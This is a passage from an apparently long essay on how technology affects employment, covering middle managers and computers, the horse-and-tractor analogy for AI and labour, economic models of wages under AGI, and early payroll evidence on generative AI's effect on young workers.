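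Earlier research had often found the opposite, that computers went with more middle managers. The 1997 study tried to explain the conflicting findings with a survey of more than a hundred city governments. Computers tended to go with fewer middle managers where senior officials controlled both the city's main decisions and its computing, and with more where middle managers had more control. This may not hold for companies, and it is hard to separate cause from effect in a survey taken at one time. But the result makes sense, since few managers would choose a system that eliminated their own jobs. It suggests that computers can either increase or reduce the number of middle managers, depending on who decides how to use them.

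The layoffs barely show in the national figures. The economist David Gordon pointed out that managers' share of nonfarm employment rose from 12.6 per cent in 1989 to 13.6 per cent in 1995, in the middle of corporate downsizing. The number of managers grew by about 52 per cent from 1984 to 2000, compared with about 30 per cent for all employment. It grew by another 17 per cent from 2000 to 2012, while total employment hardly grew.

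Estimates of the number of American managers depend on who is counted. *Underpaid Workers, Bloated Corporations*, an article in the magazine Dissent, cites an international comparison that put the number of managers and administrators at 15 million in 1989. *The Changing Employment Circumstances of Managers* (Osterman, 2006) puts the number of managers in 2003 at just under 6.5 million. The two figures count different groups, so the gap between them does not measure job losses. Household surveys tend to produce higher numbers than employer surveys because they rely on people's descriptions of their own jobs and include the self-employed.

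The growth is also slower on the narrower definition. Yerger (2022) found that management occupations rose from 5.51 per cent of jobs across 228 American industries in 2002 to 5.83 per cent in 2020. Yerger concludes that management did not grow excessively and that companies did not sharply cut their middle and lower managers. Restaurants and shops laid off many non-managers during the pandemic, which may have raised the 2020 share slightly. Gavett and Sawhney (2025), in *What's the Future of Middle Management?*, also report that middle managers' share of the American labour force has risen despite the predictions.

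The layoffs were still real. A company can make the news by dismissing a thousand managers in a week, while thousands of smaller employers each hire one unnoticed. A 55-year-old manager dismissed by a manufacturer in 1991 might never have found a comparable job, even though the occupation was growing. As with the telephone operators, the totals reveal little about the people who lost their posts. In 2003 only 2.9 per cent of managers were unemployed, less than half the rate for the whole workforce, but that average includes many people who had never worked for a company that was cutting levels of management.

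### Why the number of managers kept growing

In *The Truth about Middle Managers*, Osterman combined interviews with more than thirty years of employment data, which showed that the number of middle managers had risen dramatically. The managers he interviewed felt insecure and had lost much of their loyalty to the company, but they still liked the work and were loyal to their teams. He argued that restructuring changed the job more than it reduced the need for it. Someone still had to settle conflicts between departments and decide each day whether cost, quality or speed mattered most. When a company removed a level of management, those decisions moved to the managers who remained.

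The sociologist Adam Goldstein offered another explanation in *Revenge of the Managers* (2012), a study of American industries from 1984 to 2001. Investors in those years wanted companies to cut labour costs and thought they had too many managers. But Goldstein found that the methods companies used, including mergers, layoffs and new computer systems, were associated with more managers relative to other staff and higher managerial pay. He suggests that cutting and reorganising a workforce is itself managerial work. Workers who have lost their union or fear for their jobs may also need closer supervision.

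The two explanations are fairly compatible, and each accounts for something the 1958 forecast left out. Leavitt and Whisler treated middle managers mainly as people who collect information and pass it on. If that had been the whole job, cheaper computers should have reduced their number. A third possibility is that managers tend to hire more people than the company needs because they gain pay and status from having a larger staff. Drucker's complaint about the company's midriff suggests this. Industry totals do not easily separate useful managers from surplus ones, because they count both alike.

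### Flatter at the top

The employment counts cover the whole economy and don't show how companies arrange their managers. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) studied this using a consulting firm's pay survey, which recorded managers' job descriptions and who reported to whom in more than 300 large American companies. The data run from 1986 to the late 1990s.

They found that the number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four in 1986 to about seven by the end of the period. The number of positions between the chief executive and the division heads, the lowest managers responsible for a business unit's profits, fell by about a quarter. Part of that fall came from companies doing without a chief operating officer, the deputy through whom division heads had often reported.

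Pay changed as well. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat*, an account of the research for general readers, explains that junior managers earned less in flatter firms than in taller ones, while senior managers earned more. More of the senior managers' pay came from long-term incentives, as it would for partners in a law firm.

This is good evidence that large companies flattened. The data follow the same firms over time, so a change in which firms answered the survey is unlikely to explain the result. But they cover only the top of each company. A division head might have thousands of employees and several levels of managers below, and Rajan and Wulf's data cannot show whether the company removed any of those levels. Their results therefore do not conflict with the rising national counts of managers. A firm that abolishes one post near the top and hires two hundred plant and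 office managers becomes flatter by their measure but adds to the national count.

Flattening also did not necessarily push decisions down to people closer to the customer, as consultants had promised. In *The Rise of the Functional Manager*, Guadalupe, Wulf and Li found that most of the chief executive's new direct reports were functional managers rather than heads of business units. Each functional manager was responsible for one activity, such as finance, marketing or technology, across the whole company. When a company puts one person in charge of marketing everywhere, the heads of its business units lose some of their control over it.

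In a 2012 follow-up article, *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised*, Wulf reported that chief executives of flatter firms were more involved with the managers just below them, and that top teams kept more control. She concluded that flattening can do the opposite of what its supporters claim. Leavitt and Whisler had predicted that computers would let top executives take back decisions. Wulf's evidence does not prove that computers were the reason, but their forecast was much more accurate on this point than on the number of managers.

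### A model of who asks whom

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, built a model that can be used to explain why a new technology might give workers more freedom in one case and less in another. In the model, work produces problems that someone must know how to solve. Training every worker to solve every problem would be wasteful, because most of that knowledge would rarely be used. So workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rare ones up to a manager, who specializes in them. Problems the manager cannot solve go up another level.

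Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and passes a fraction f of these problems up to a manager, who spends a fraction h of an hour on each. Each worker then takes up a fraction fh of a manager's time, so the manager's span, the number of workers one manager can support, is 1/(fh). If workers pass up one problem in five (f = 0.2) and each takes half an hour (h = 0.5), a worker takes up a tenth of a manager's time and the span is 10. If better tools or training halve f to 0.1, the span doubles to 20.

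The effect is larger at higher levels of management. A firm with 1,000 workers and a span of 10 at every level has 100 front-line managers, 10 middle managers above them and 1 manager at the top, or 111 in all. With a span of 20, it needs 50 front-line managers, 3 middle managers and 1 at the top, or 54 in all. The number of front-line managers falls by half, and the number of middle managers falls by more than two thirds. This assumes that managers at each level pass up problems at the same rate as workers do.

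It also assumes that the firm still has 1,000 workers. If lower costs bring in enough new business for the firm to hire another 1,000, it needs about as many managers as before. The number of managers can therefore grow even when each one supervises more people, for the same reason that the number of car workers could grow as machines improved.

In the model, the firm can also choose how much its workers should know. If a manager costs $60 an hour, f = 0.2 and h = 0.5, managers' help costs $6 for each hour that a worker works. Halving f would save $3, so it is worth paying up to $3 an hour for the training or software that does it. If a better telephone system halves h, the time each question takes, help costs $3 and halving f would save only $1.50. The firm then has less reason to invest in what its workers know, and it may even hire people who know less and let them ask more.

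When information becomes easier to get, workers decide more on their own, so f falls and spans widen. When communication becomes easier, decisions move up to managers, and the effect on spans is uncertain because workers ask more questions but each takes less time. If h halves from 0.5 to 0.25 and f doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the span is 10 again.

In Garicano's model, managers only solve problems. They do not hire, encourage, watch or dismiss anyone. They also do not negotiate with other departments, which was a large part of what Osterman's managers did. The model is best read as an account of one reason for having managers.

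### Two kinds of technology in a thousand factories

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country had to decide serious matters alone because asking the government at home took too long. Cheap communication moved those decisions to the capital. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because they have better information.

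To test the idea, Bloom and his co-authors used a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers in the United States and seven European countries. It asked how much a plant manager could spend without permission from head office, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. It also asked whether workers set their own pace and shared out tasks themselves, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. The interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance, and the managers did not know that anyone was scoring their answers. The researchers could match about 1,000 manufacturers with separate records of the technology they used.

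The researchers chose two technologies that mainly make information easier to access. Enterprise resource planning software helps plant managers by bringing a company's data on orders, stock, production and finance into one system. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing tools help workers on the factory floor. To study communication, the researchers looked at intranets, private networks that connect a company's sites.

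| Technology | Plant manager's freedom from head office | Workers' freedom from the plant manager | Plant manager's span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning | More | – | – |
| Computer-assisted design and manufacturing | – | More | Wider |
| Intranet | Less | Less, but not statistically significant | No clear effect |

The pattern matches the model, and the opposite signs in the first column help rule out other explanations. If the main effect of computers was to let head office watch its plants, planning software and intranets should both have reduced the plant manager's freedom, and if it was to help plants coordinate with one another, both should have increased it. Earlier studies that measured only the number of computers per worker would have mixed the effects of the two technologies, which may be one reason their results often disagreed.

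Firms that trust their plant managers might also be more likely to buy planning software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have the software, and distance should have no other connection with how a firm delegates. They again found that the software increased plant managers' freedom, but the estimated effect was many times larger than in the simple comparison and much less precise, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

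Of the main results, the finding on spans matters most for the number of managers, but it is also the weakest. The researchers had no similar test for design and manufacturing tools, so the link between those tools and wider spans is only a correlation. It is also small. They calculate that if 60 per cent more plants adopted the tools, the average plant manager's span would rise by about 0.4 per cent. For a manager with ten direct reports, that is an increase of 0.04 reports, though the figure is low partly because few plants had the tools to begin with.

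## The argument that workers could go the way of the horse, 1979 to 2026

Engines changed the work of farmers and smiths and replaced the animals they worked with. One comparison with AI casts today's workers as the horses, employers as the farmers and AI as the tractors. Tractors benefited many farmers, as well as people who bought food, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 88 per cent between 1920 and 1959.

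People who think AI could put workers out of jobs for good often cite horses, which had no other occupation to move into. Farmers' children, by contrast, could become teachers, and young women who would once have become telephone operators could become typists. Edwards (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs paper from that January about whether the same could happen to humans as to horses, and sums up how concerned its readers should be as "Quite, but not too much".

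DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey's version of the question: "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" When steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, many new uses for coal became profitable, so demand for it could grow. Engines also made transport and farm work cheaper. People bought much more transport as a result, but engines rather than horses did the extra work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), point out that even unlimited growth in demand for transport would have done little for horses.

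### Leontief on harvests and oats

The best-known versions of the argument come from Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), which he based on testimony to Congress, he used horses to criticise the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers.

Suppose a district harvests 10,000 bushels of wheat every year. With 100 horses, the harvest per horse is 100 bushels. It rises to 1,000 bushels once tractors have replaced 90 of the horses, and to 10,000 when one horse is left. Meanwhile, the harvest per tractor falls as farmers buy more tractors. By this measure horses get more productive every year, even though farmers are replacing them with tractors, which are better value.

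The average harvest per horse is misleading because it doesn't show how much one more horse would add, which is what matters to a farmer deciding whether to keep it. Figures for AI have the same problem. If a firm's output per employee doubles after it adopts AI, its employees may have become more valuable, or the firm may need fewer of them.

Leontief explicitly compared workers to horses in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints the text. He wrote that earlier machines had replaced muscle but still needed people to guide them, so demand for mental work grew and wages rose with it. Now computers were replacing mental work too, and in principle a machine could replace anyone who worked by following specific instructions. He thought displaced workers were no more certain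 to find other jobs than displaced horses had been to find another productive use.

He also explained why lower wages would not solve the problem. A farmer could delay buying a tractor by feeding the horses fewer oats, but only for a while, because tractors kept improving and horses had to eat. Cutting pay could likewise postpone automation, but pay can't fall far before people can't live on it.

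Leontief expected the growth of services to mask job losses for some time. As people got richer, they spent more on services, which created jobs even as computers eliminated others. But that shift would have to slow once services made up most of the economy, and the losses would then become visible. He thought machines could not replace creative imagination, though he added that relatively few people win wide recognition for theirs.

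American unemployment was above 10 per cent when Leontief was writing in late 1982 and early 1983, and he believed it was rising from one business cycle to the next. But it was 5.5 per cent or lower in several later periods, according to Conversable Economist, which argues that new technology contributed to unequal pay instead. So Leontief was wrong about the computers of his time, which could do only a narrow range of mental work. It is harder to use that record to test his argument about what would happen if machines could do nearly all mental work.

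### How many horses there were

People who use the comparison disagree about how fast horses disappeared. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, wrote in December 2025 that 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Others put the fall from the peak at 70 per cent by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. Most of this disagreement can be resolved with the farm census. The figures below come from the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules* and exclude Alaska and Hawaii.

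| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Change since 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | – |
| 1900 | 21.5 | – |
| 1910 | 24.0 | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | – |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −45% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −70% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −88% |

The number of horses and mules fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950, not 90. *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*, another table from the same census, also shows a 60 per cent fall for horses alone. The figure of 70 per cent by 1950 is right, and 85 per cent by 1960 is slightly too low. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives nearly the same result from a separate government series, with a fall of 44 per cent from 1920 to 1940 and then 46 per cent of the remainder by 1950, or 70 per cent altogether.

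The error matters because Jones uses the horse to argue that a machine can improve steadily for a long time and then take over suddenly. The census shows a more gradual decline. The number of horses and mules on farms fell by about a quarter in the 1920s, another quarter in the 1930s, 45 per cent in the 1940s and 61 per cent in the 1950s. The decline sped up as tractors became able to do more farm jobs. It was still fast compared with the eighty years of growth before it.

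The number of horses in towns fell earlier. *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a bulletin from the same department, counts 3.2 million horses away from farms in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920, a fall of 46 per cent during a decade when the number of farm animals was still growing. Quoted peaks range from about 25 million to more than 27 million, probably because only some writers include non-farm horses.

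The totals also don't show how little work the remaining animals did. Csorba cites a survey which found that about two thirds of the farms still using horses or mules in 1956 worked them on fewer than ten days that year. Some farmers kept horses only for riding.

At first, numbers fell mainly because owners bred fewer replacements. At the start of 1920, farms had about 1.2 million foals born the previous year. By 1930 they had 495,000, a fall of 59 per cent, while the total number of horses fell by 32 per cent. Slaughter became important later. Inspected plants killed horses and mules for animal food in numbers equal to 6 per cent of the year's decline in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956.

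For an occupation, the nearest equivalent to breeding fewer foals is hiring fewer beginners. But the number of people who need an income doesn't shrink when employers need fewer workers. If demand for human work fell as far as demand for horses did, people would face low pay or unemployment, which a population count would not show.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of a stable

Horses also had a comparative advantage, which is a common reason for expecting people always to have work. Comparative advantage guarantees that a horse has a best use, but that use may be worth less than the horse's feed and stable.

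Suppose a farmer can hire as many tractors as needed at a fixed daily price that includes fuel and a driver. If one tractor hauls as much as four horses, a horse's day of hauling is worth a quarter of that price, since the farmer could get the same hauling done by tractor for that amount. The last column shows the horse's daily cost, including feed, stabling and the labour of tending and driving it. The prices are invented.

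| Stage | Tractor's daily price | Horses needed to match it at hauling | Horses needed to match it at ploughing | Value of a horse's day of hauling | Daily cost of the horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tractor | $12 | 4 | 10 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Rubber tyres | $12 | 8 | 10 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Cheaper feed | $12 | 8 | 10 | $1.50 | $1.40 |
| Cheaper tractor | $8 | 8 | 10 | $1.00 | $1.40 |

The horse has a comparative advantage in hauling at every stage, because the tractor always outperforms it by more at ploughing. When the farmer has an early tractor, the horse is still worth keeping. Rubber tyres then make the tractor twice as good at hauling, and the horse costs 50 cents a day more than it is worth. Cheaper feed makes the horse worth keeping for a while longer, as in Leontief's example of the oats, but the farmer sells it when tractors get cheaper too.

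Feed got cheaper as tractors spread, but the labour of looking after horses became much more expensive in the 1940s. Csorba cites a study in the South in 1943, which found that using tractors instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for certain jobs.

In the comparison with horses, the cost of having AI do the work corresponds to the tractor's price, and the lowest pay a person can live on corresponds to the cost of keeping the horse. If software can do an hour of a translator's work for 50 cents, customers who want only the translated text will not pay a translator much more than that, even if translating is what the translator does best. But the translator may not have to accept 50 cents an hour, because other work may pay better. The comparison holds only if AI can also do all of that other work cheaply enough to push pay below what the translator can live on.

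The example also depends on the farmer always being able to hire another tractor at the same price. If tractors are scarce, using one for hauling means leaving a field unploughed, so the horse is worth more. Computing capacity is also scarce, so people can be worth hiring when AI can be used for more valuable work.

### Can people keep finding new tasks?

Horses could do little besides pull things and carry people. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed what people could still do better than machines, including handling objects, using common sense, setting goals and coming up with useful new ideas. They expected these advantages to last at least another decade.

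In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) adds that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people. He uses "perfect substitute" to mean a machine that replaces the same number of workers in every task. If an AI can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics and leave the programming to AI. He also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new machines to produce more, as a farmer does with a tractor.

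The first half of this argument fits the history badly. For decades tractors could replace horses well in some tasks but poorly in others, which delayed the horse's decline but didn't prevent it. The worked example shows why, since the horse is replaced even though the tractor is better at ploughing than at hauling. Tabarrok himself accepts that people could produce more and still earn less if AI makes what they produce cheap enough.

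A stronger objection to the comparison with horses is that people can operate machines. Tractors raised what a farmer could produce in an hour because each tractor needed a driver, and the same was true of most machines in the past two centuries, while a horse worked at roughly the same speed in 1950 as in 1900. Whether people keep this advantage depends on whether machines still need operators.

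### Owners and voters

Unlike horses, people can also own property and live on the income from it. In a 1982 essay quoted by Conversable Economist, Leontief gave the example of a prosperous Iowa farm family. In the 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week and lived mostly on what amounted to wages. Fifty years later it worked far less and might have earned less from its labour, but it lived much better because it owned the machines.

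Conversable Economist points out that most of that family's neighbours had left farming by then. The families who stayed were those who could afford the machines. A Southern sharecropper whose landlord bought a cotton picker did not own any of it, so its higher output did not replace the sharecropper's lost income. Most workers today are closer to the sharecropper than to the families who owned machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that in every known society, the poorest half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of total wealth.

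Governments can spread ownership more widely. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. That amount can usefully supplement a wage but is far too small to replace one.

Leontief wrote in 1979 that people "are not horses", because they can reason and vote, although Brynjolfsson and McAfee present voting as one of the differences he missed. In 1983 he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged it to the military budget. He wanted voters to choose shorter working hours and public payments to top up wages. The average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which he thought had prevented a lot of unemployment, but it was still 41.8 hours in 1977.

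Unlike horses, workers can vote, but this helps them only if they have enough political power. Many of the tenants who lost their places on cotton farms in the 1930s could not vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people who lose out can revolt. The threat of revolt may give governments a reason to act, but it does not make anyone's labour more valuable.

Owning property and voting can protect people's incomes even if AI can do every job. But they don't guarantee that people will still have jobs, unless voters reserve some work for humans by law.

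### Customers who want a person

Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that a complete collapse in demand for labour is very unlikely because people, unlike horses, buy things and decide where the money saved by automation goes. If AI makes accounting cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, perhaps a restaurant meal or care for an elderly parent. Demand for labour would reach zero only if no product involved human work at any stage, from design to delivery.

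In Albrecht's example, AI does all the work in 85 per cent of the economy. If the other 15 per cent of spending goes to things such as live performance, surgery and personal care, and at least 30 per cent of that pays for labour, then labour's share of income is at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as reliable as the two percentages he starts with.

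Most workers could also be in serious trouble even if demand for labour never reached zero. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 4.5 per cent, output would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total pay the same. Horses lost most of their jobs on farms, yet they would pass Albrecht's test too, because Americans still keep millions of them for riding and sport.

The more important question is how strongly customers will prefer a human. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think this preference is the best reason to expect human work to last, because people go to bars for company as well as drinks and value a coach who motivates them. Albrecht cites research that credits rising incomes, rather than changing prices, with over 75 per cent of the long-run shift from farming to manufacturing to services. He also cites experiments in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent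 if a human had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had.

Past spending is limited evidence that people prefer human workers. Richer people bought more health care and education, but until recently only people could provide these, so the spending does not show whether buyers wanted a doctor or just wanted to be well. The art experiments come closer to testing a preference for human work, though few people work in jobs like selling exclusive art.

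Albrecht discusses an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services. Trammell compares this with Coca-Cola, whose original drink once had half of the soda market but fell to less than 20 per cent as new drinks appeared. Albrecht replies that new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once. That is a good answer to a prediction that spending on human services will fall to zero, but spending could still shrink for most services without disappearing for any.

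People also need money to pay for human services. If most people lost their wages, the demand for waiters and therapists would depend on who owned the AI and how much money the government redistributed.

### What if AI can do the next job too?

*No Humans Need Apply* argues that people whose jobs became obsolete used to find new ones because each machine replaced only particular tasks, and employers still needed their broader mental abilities. A weaver who lost work to a machine could become a clerk. If AI can do the clerk's work as well, people may still spend more because cloth is cheaper, but without creating a job for the weaver.

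This objection is much more serious in late 2026 than it was in 2015. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades and carry out long programming tasks with little help. Coming up with useful new ideas therefore no longer safely belongs on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's list, and Leontief's exception for creative imagination also looks doubtful. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's forecast was reasonable, but it covered only ten years, which have now passed.

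AI is still not a general substitute for human workers. It makes mistakes that people have to catch, and robots have made less progress with skilled physical work than software has with mental work. Tabarrok says rapid progress in robotics is one thing that could undermine his case, particularly if AI stopped adding much to other technology at the same time. Tractors also had gaps in what they could do, which manufacturers closed one by one, so the gaps in AI and robotics may not last.

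Albrecht agrees that if AI becomes a perfect substitute for workers, employers will use only AI if it is even slightly cheaper, but he doubts it will become one soon. So the disagreement is less about economics than about how far AI will develop and what it will cost. Employment data since 2022 can show how much work AI has replaced so far, but not how much it will eventually replace.

### Models in which machines can do all the work

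Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what would happen to wages if AI reached that point. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task a human can. They divide work into tiny tasks that vary widely in how much computing they need. In their model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one does not easily make up for doing less of another.

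A small version of the model shows how automation can raise wages and then lower them. Suppose there are 100 workers and 300 machines, and a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do. If machines can do half of all tasks, only workers can do the other half. There are fewer workers than machines for the same number of tasks, so human work is scarcer and a worker earns more than a machine.

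If an economy has 100 workers and 300 machines, and machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, the remaining 10 per cent does not need all 100 workers. Some of them have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what a machine earns. This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds machines' share of all workers and machines, here 300 out of 400, or 75 per cent. If firms then build more machines until there are 1,900, that threshold rises to 95 per cent and human labour becomes scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in machines keeps pace with automation.

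Once machines can do every task, no amount of investment helps workers, because no scarce human tasks are left. Whether that happens depends mainly on whether human tasks are assumed to have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of tasks becomes automatable, and very complex tasks always remain | Keep rising |
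| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then recover |

The range of 5 to 20 years comes from an estimate Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. It is an input to the model, so the simulations are not evidence of when AGI will arrive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the same scenarios and concludes that, because they differ so much, policy has to be able to change as AI develops.

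In Korinek and Suh's model, society can also keep wages up by reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge. They call these "nostalgic jobs". Slowing automation can help workers too, but the economy gives up a growing amount of output.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a less bleak result for wages. He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing capacity, and that this capacity grows without limit. In his model, growth would stall without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, but not without supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people.

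Comparative advantage does not prevent AI from replacing workers. If only people did some essential kind of work, the amount of that work would stay fixed while AI's output grew. The economy would need more and more of it, so using some compute to do that work would become worthwhile.

In Restrepo's model, a worker who does the same work as AI earns the value of the compute that the worker saves. If replacing an hour of nursing takes 200 units of compute, and each unit could produce 20 cents' worth of goods elsewhere, a nurse earns $40 an hour. The horse's value in the earlier example follows the same rule, and it kept falling because tractors became better and cheaper. Wages in Restrepo's model don't keep falling, because he assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops decreasing, and because extra compute always has other productive uses. He finds that average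 wages end up higher than before AGI.

But labour's share of income falls towards zero. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute and machines supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. When machines supply 9,900 units, workers' share falls to 1 per cent, even though their pay hasn't changed.

That point could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers match at most about 100,000 brains. The comparison is rough, though, because software may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

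Fortune (2026) presented Restrepo's paper as an argument that most work isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo does write that much of today's work "may never be automated", but in his model people keep those jobs because their wages are below the cost of the compute that could replace them. If their wages rose above that cost, AI would take over the work.

The model also leaves out land and minerals, which nobody can produce more of. When Korinek and Suh added inputs like these to their own model, growth eventually stopped and wages collapsed. People also need some of the same things that machines do, including land and energy. If machines' use of them raised their prices, the same wage would buy less food and housing.

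## How the farm, forge and factory compare with generative AI, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years. In 1921, four years after Ford released the Fordson, only about one American farm in twenty had a tractor of any kind, so a study of farm jobs that year would have missed nearly all of the tractor's later effects on them. The evidence on AI is just as early but much more detailed, and it at least partly answers the four questions of what a technology replaces, what happens to demand, how long the change takes and where displaced people go.

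### Using AI and reorganising work around it

Estimates of how many people and firms use AI vary widely, depending on who answers the survey and what counts as use.

| Who was asked | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American workers | 2024–25 | Nearly 50% |
| American businesses of all sizes | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| American businesses of all sizes | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American businesses with 250 or more employees | To October 2026 | 40.7% |
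| Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, about their firms | Published early 2026 | 69% |

The figure for workers comes from surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The next three come from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Kent Applied, a consultancy, charts the answers for businesses of all sizes in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The software developer Willison averaged six surveys to get the figure for large firms in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The last row is from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives.

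AI has spread faster than the tractor did, at least by a simple count of users. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The Census Bureau asked only about that kind of use until November 2025. Tractors were on 3.6 per cent of farms in 1920. If that share grew evenly over the decade, it took six or seven years to reach 10 per cent, about three times as long as AI took.

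But a farmer who bought a tractor had spent hundreds of dollars and had to change how the farm worked to get the money back. A business can count as an AI user because one employee drafted a letter with a chatbot last week. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Ford's gains came from arranging single-purpose machines in sequence and redesigning every job around them, and few firms seem to have done anything comparable with AI yet.

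Older methods can also last a long time. Schneider and Vipond (2023) point out in *The Past and Future of Work* that water power was still a major source of energy for American factories at the end of the nineteenth century, long after steam engines became available. They think some services could keep using pre-AI methods for much of this century.

Once a firm has adopted AI, it may take over tasks faster than earlier technologies did, because subscribers often get a better version without buying new equipment. A farmer with a Fordson who wanted to weed between rows had to buy a different tractor. The number of tasks a firm can hand over to AI may therefore grow quickly even if the number of users doesn't.

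### Many office occupations at once

Smiths, carriage makers and cotton pickers lost work to different machines, mostly in different decades. People leaving one trade could look for work in another that machines had not reached. AI can write computer code, answer customers' questions and summarise legal documents, so it affects many office occupations at the same time.

Researchers usually measure that reach using O*NET, the US government's list of the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and co-authors used the AI model GPT-4 to help estimate how susceptible each task is to automation by a language model. The AI company Anthropic instead counts how often people's requests to its model Claude relate to each task. It also separates requests for Claude to do a task from requests for help with one. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed occupations.

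A job can be exposed to AI without being replaced by it. AI does some of a radiologist's tasks well, but hospitals still want radiologists. The GPT-4 ratings are also old for this field and may understate what current systems can do, and Anthropic's figures cover only its own users.

The office jobs taken by people who would otherwise have become telephone operators are now exposed to AI, so someone who cannot get one today may have to look for a different kind of work, perhaps in care, construction or a restaurant. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on the pay and on how much training the person has already paid for.

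### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

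Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, but there would have been 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as those of other young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this difference as a gap of 19 per cent. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers.

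The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups, not a count of lost jobs. If a young person who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, one group shrinks and the other grows, so the gap widens even though that person is working.

Comparing the study's headline figures over time can also exaggerate how fast the gap is growing, because the measure has changed. Earlier versions gave figures of 13 per cent and then 16 per cent, from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the simpler measure that the researchers now use, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and 19 per cent in June 2026. It therefore grew by a little over a third of a percentage point a month, somewhat slower than the half a point that Fortune (2026) reported in July from the project's monthly dashboard.

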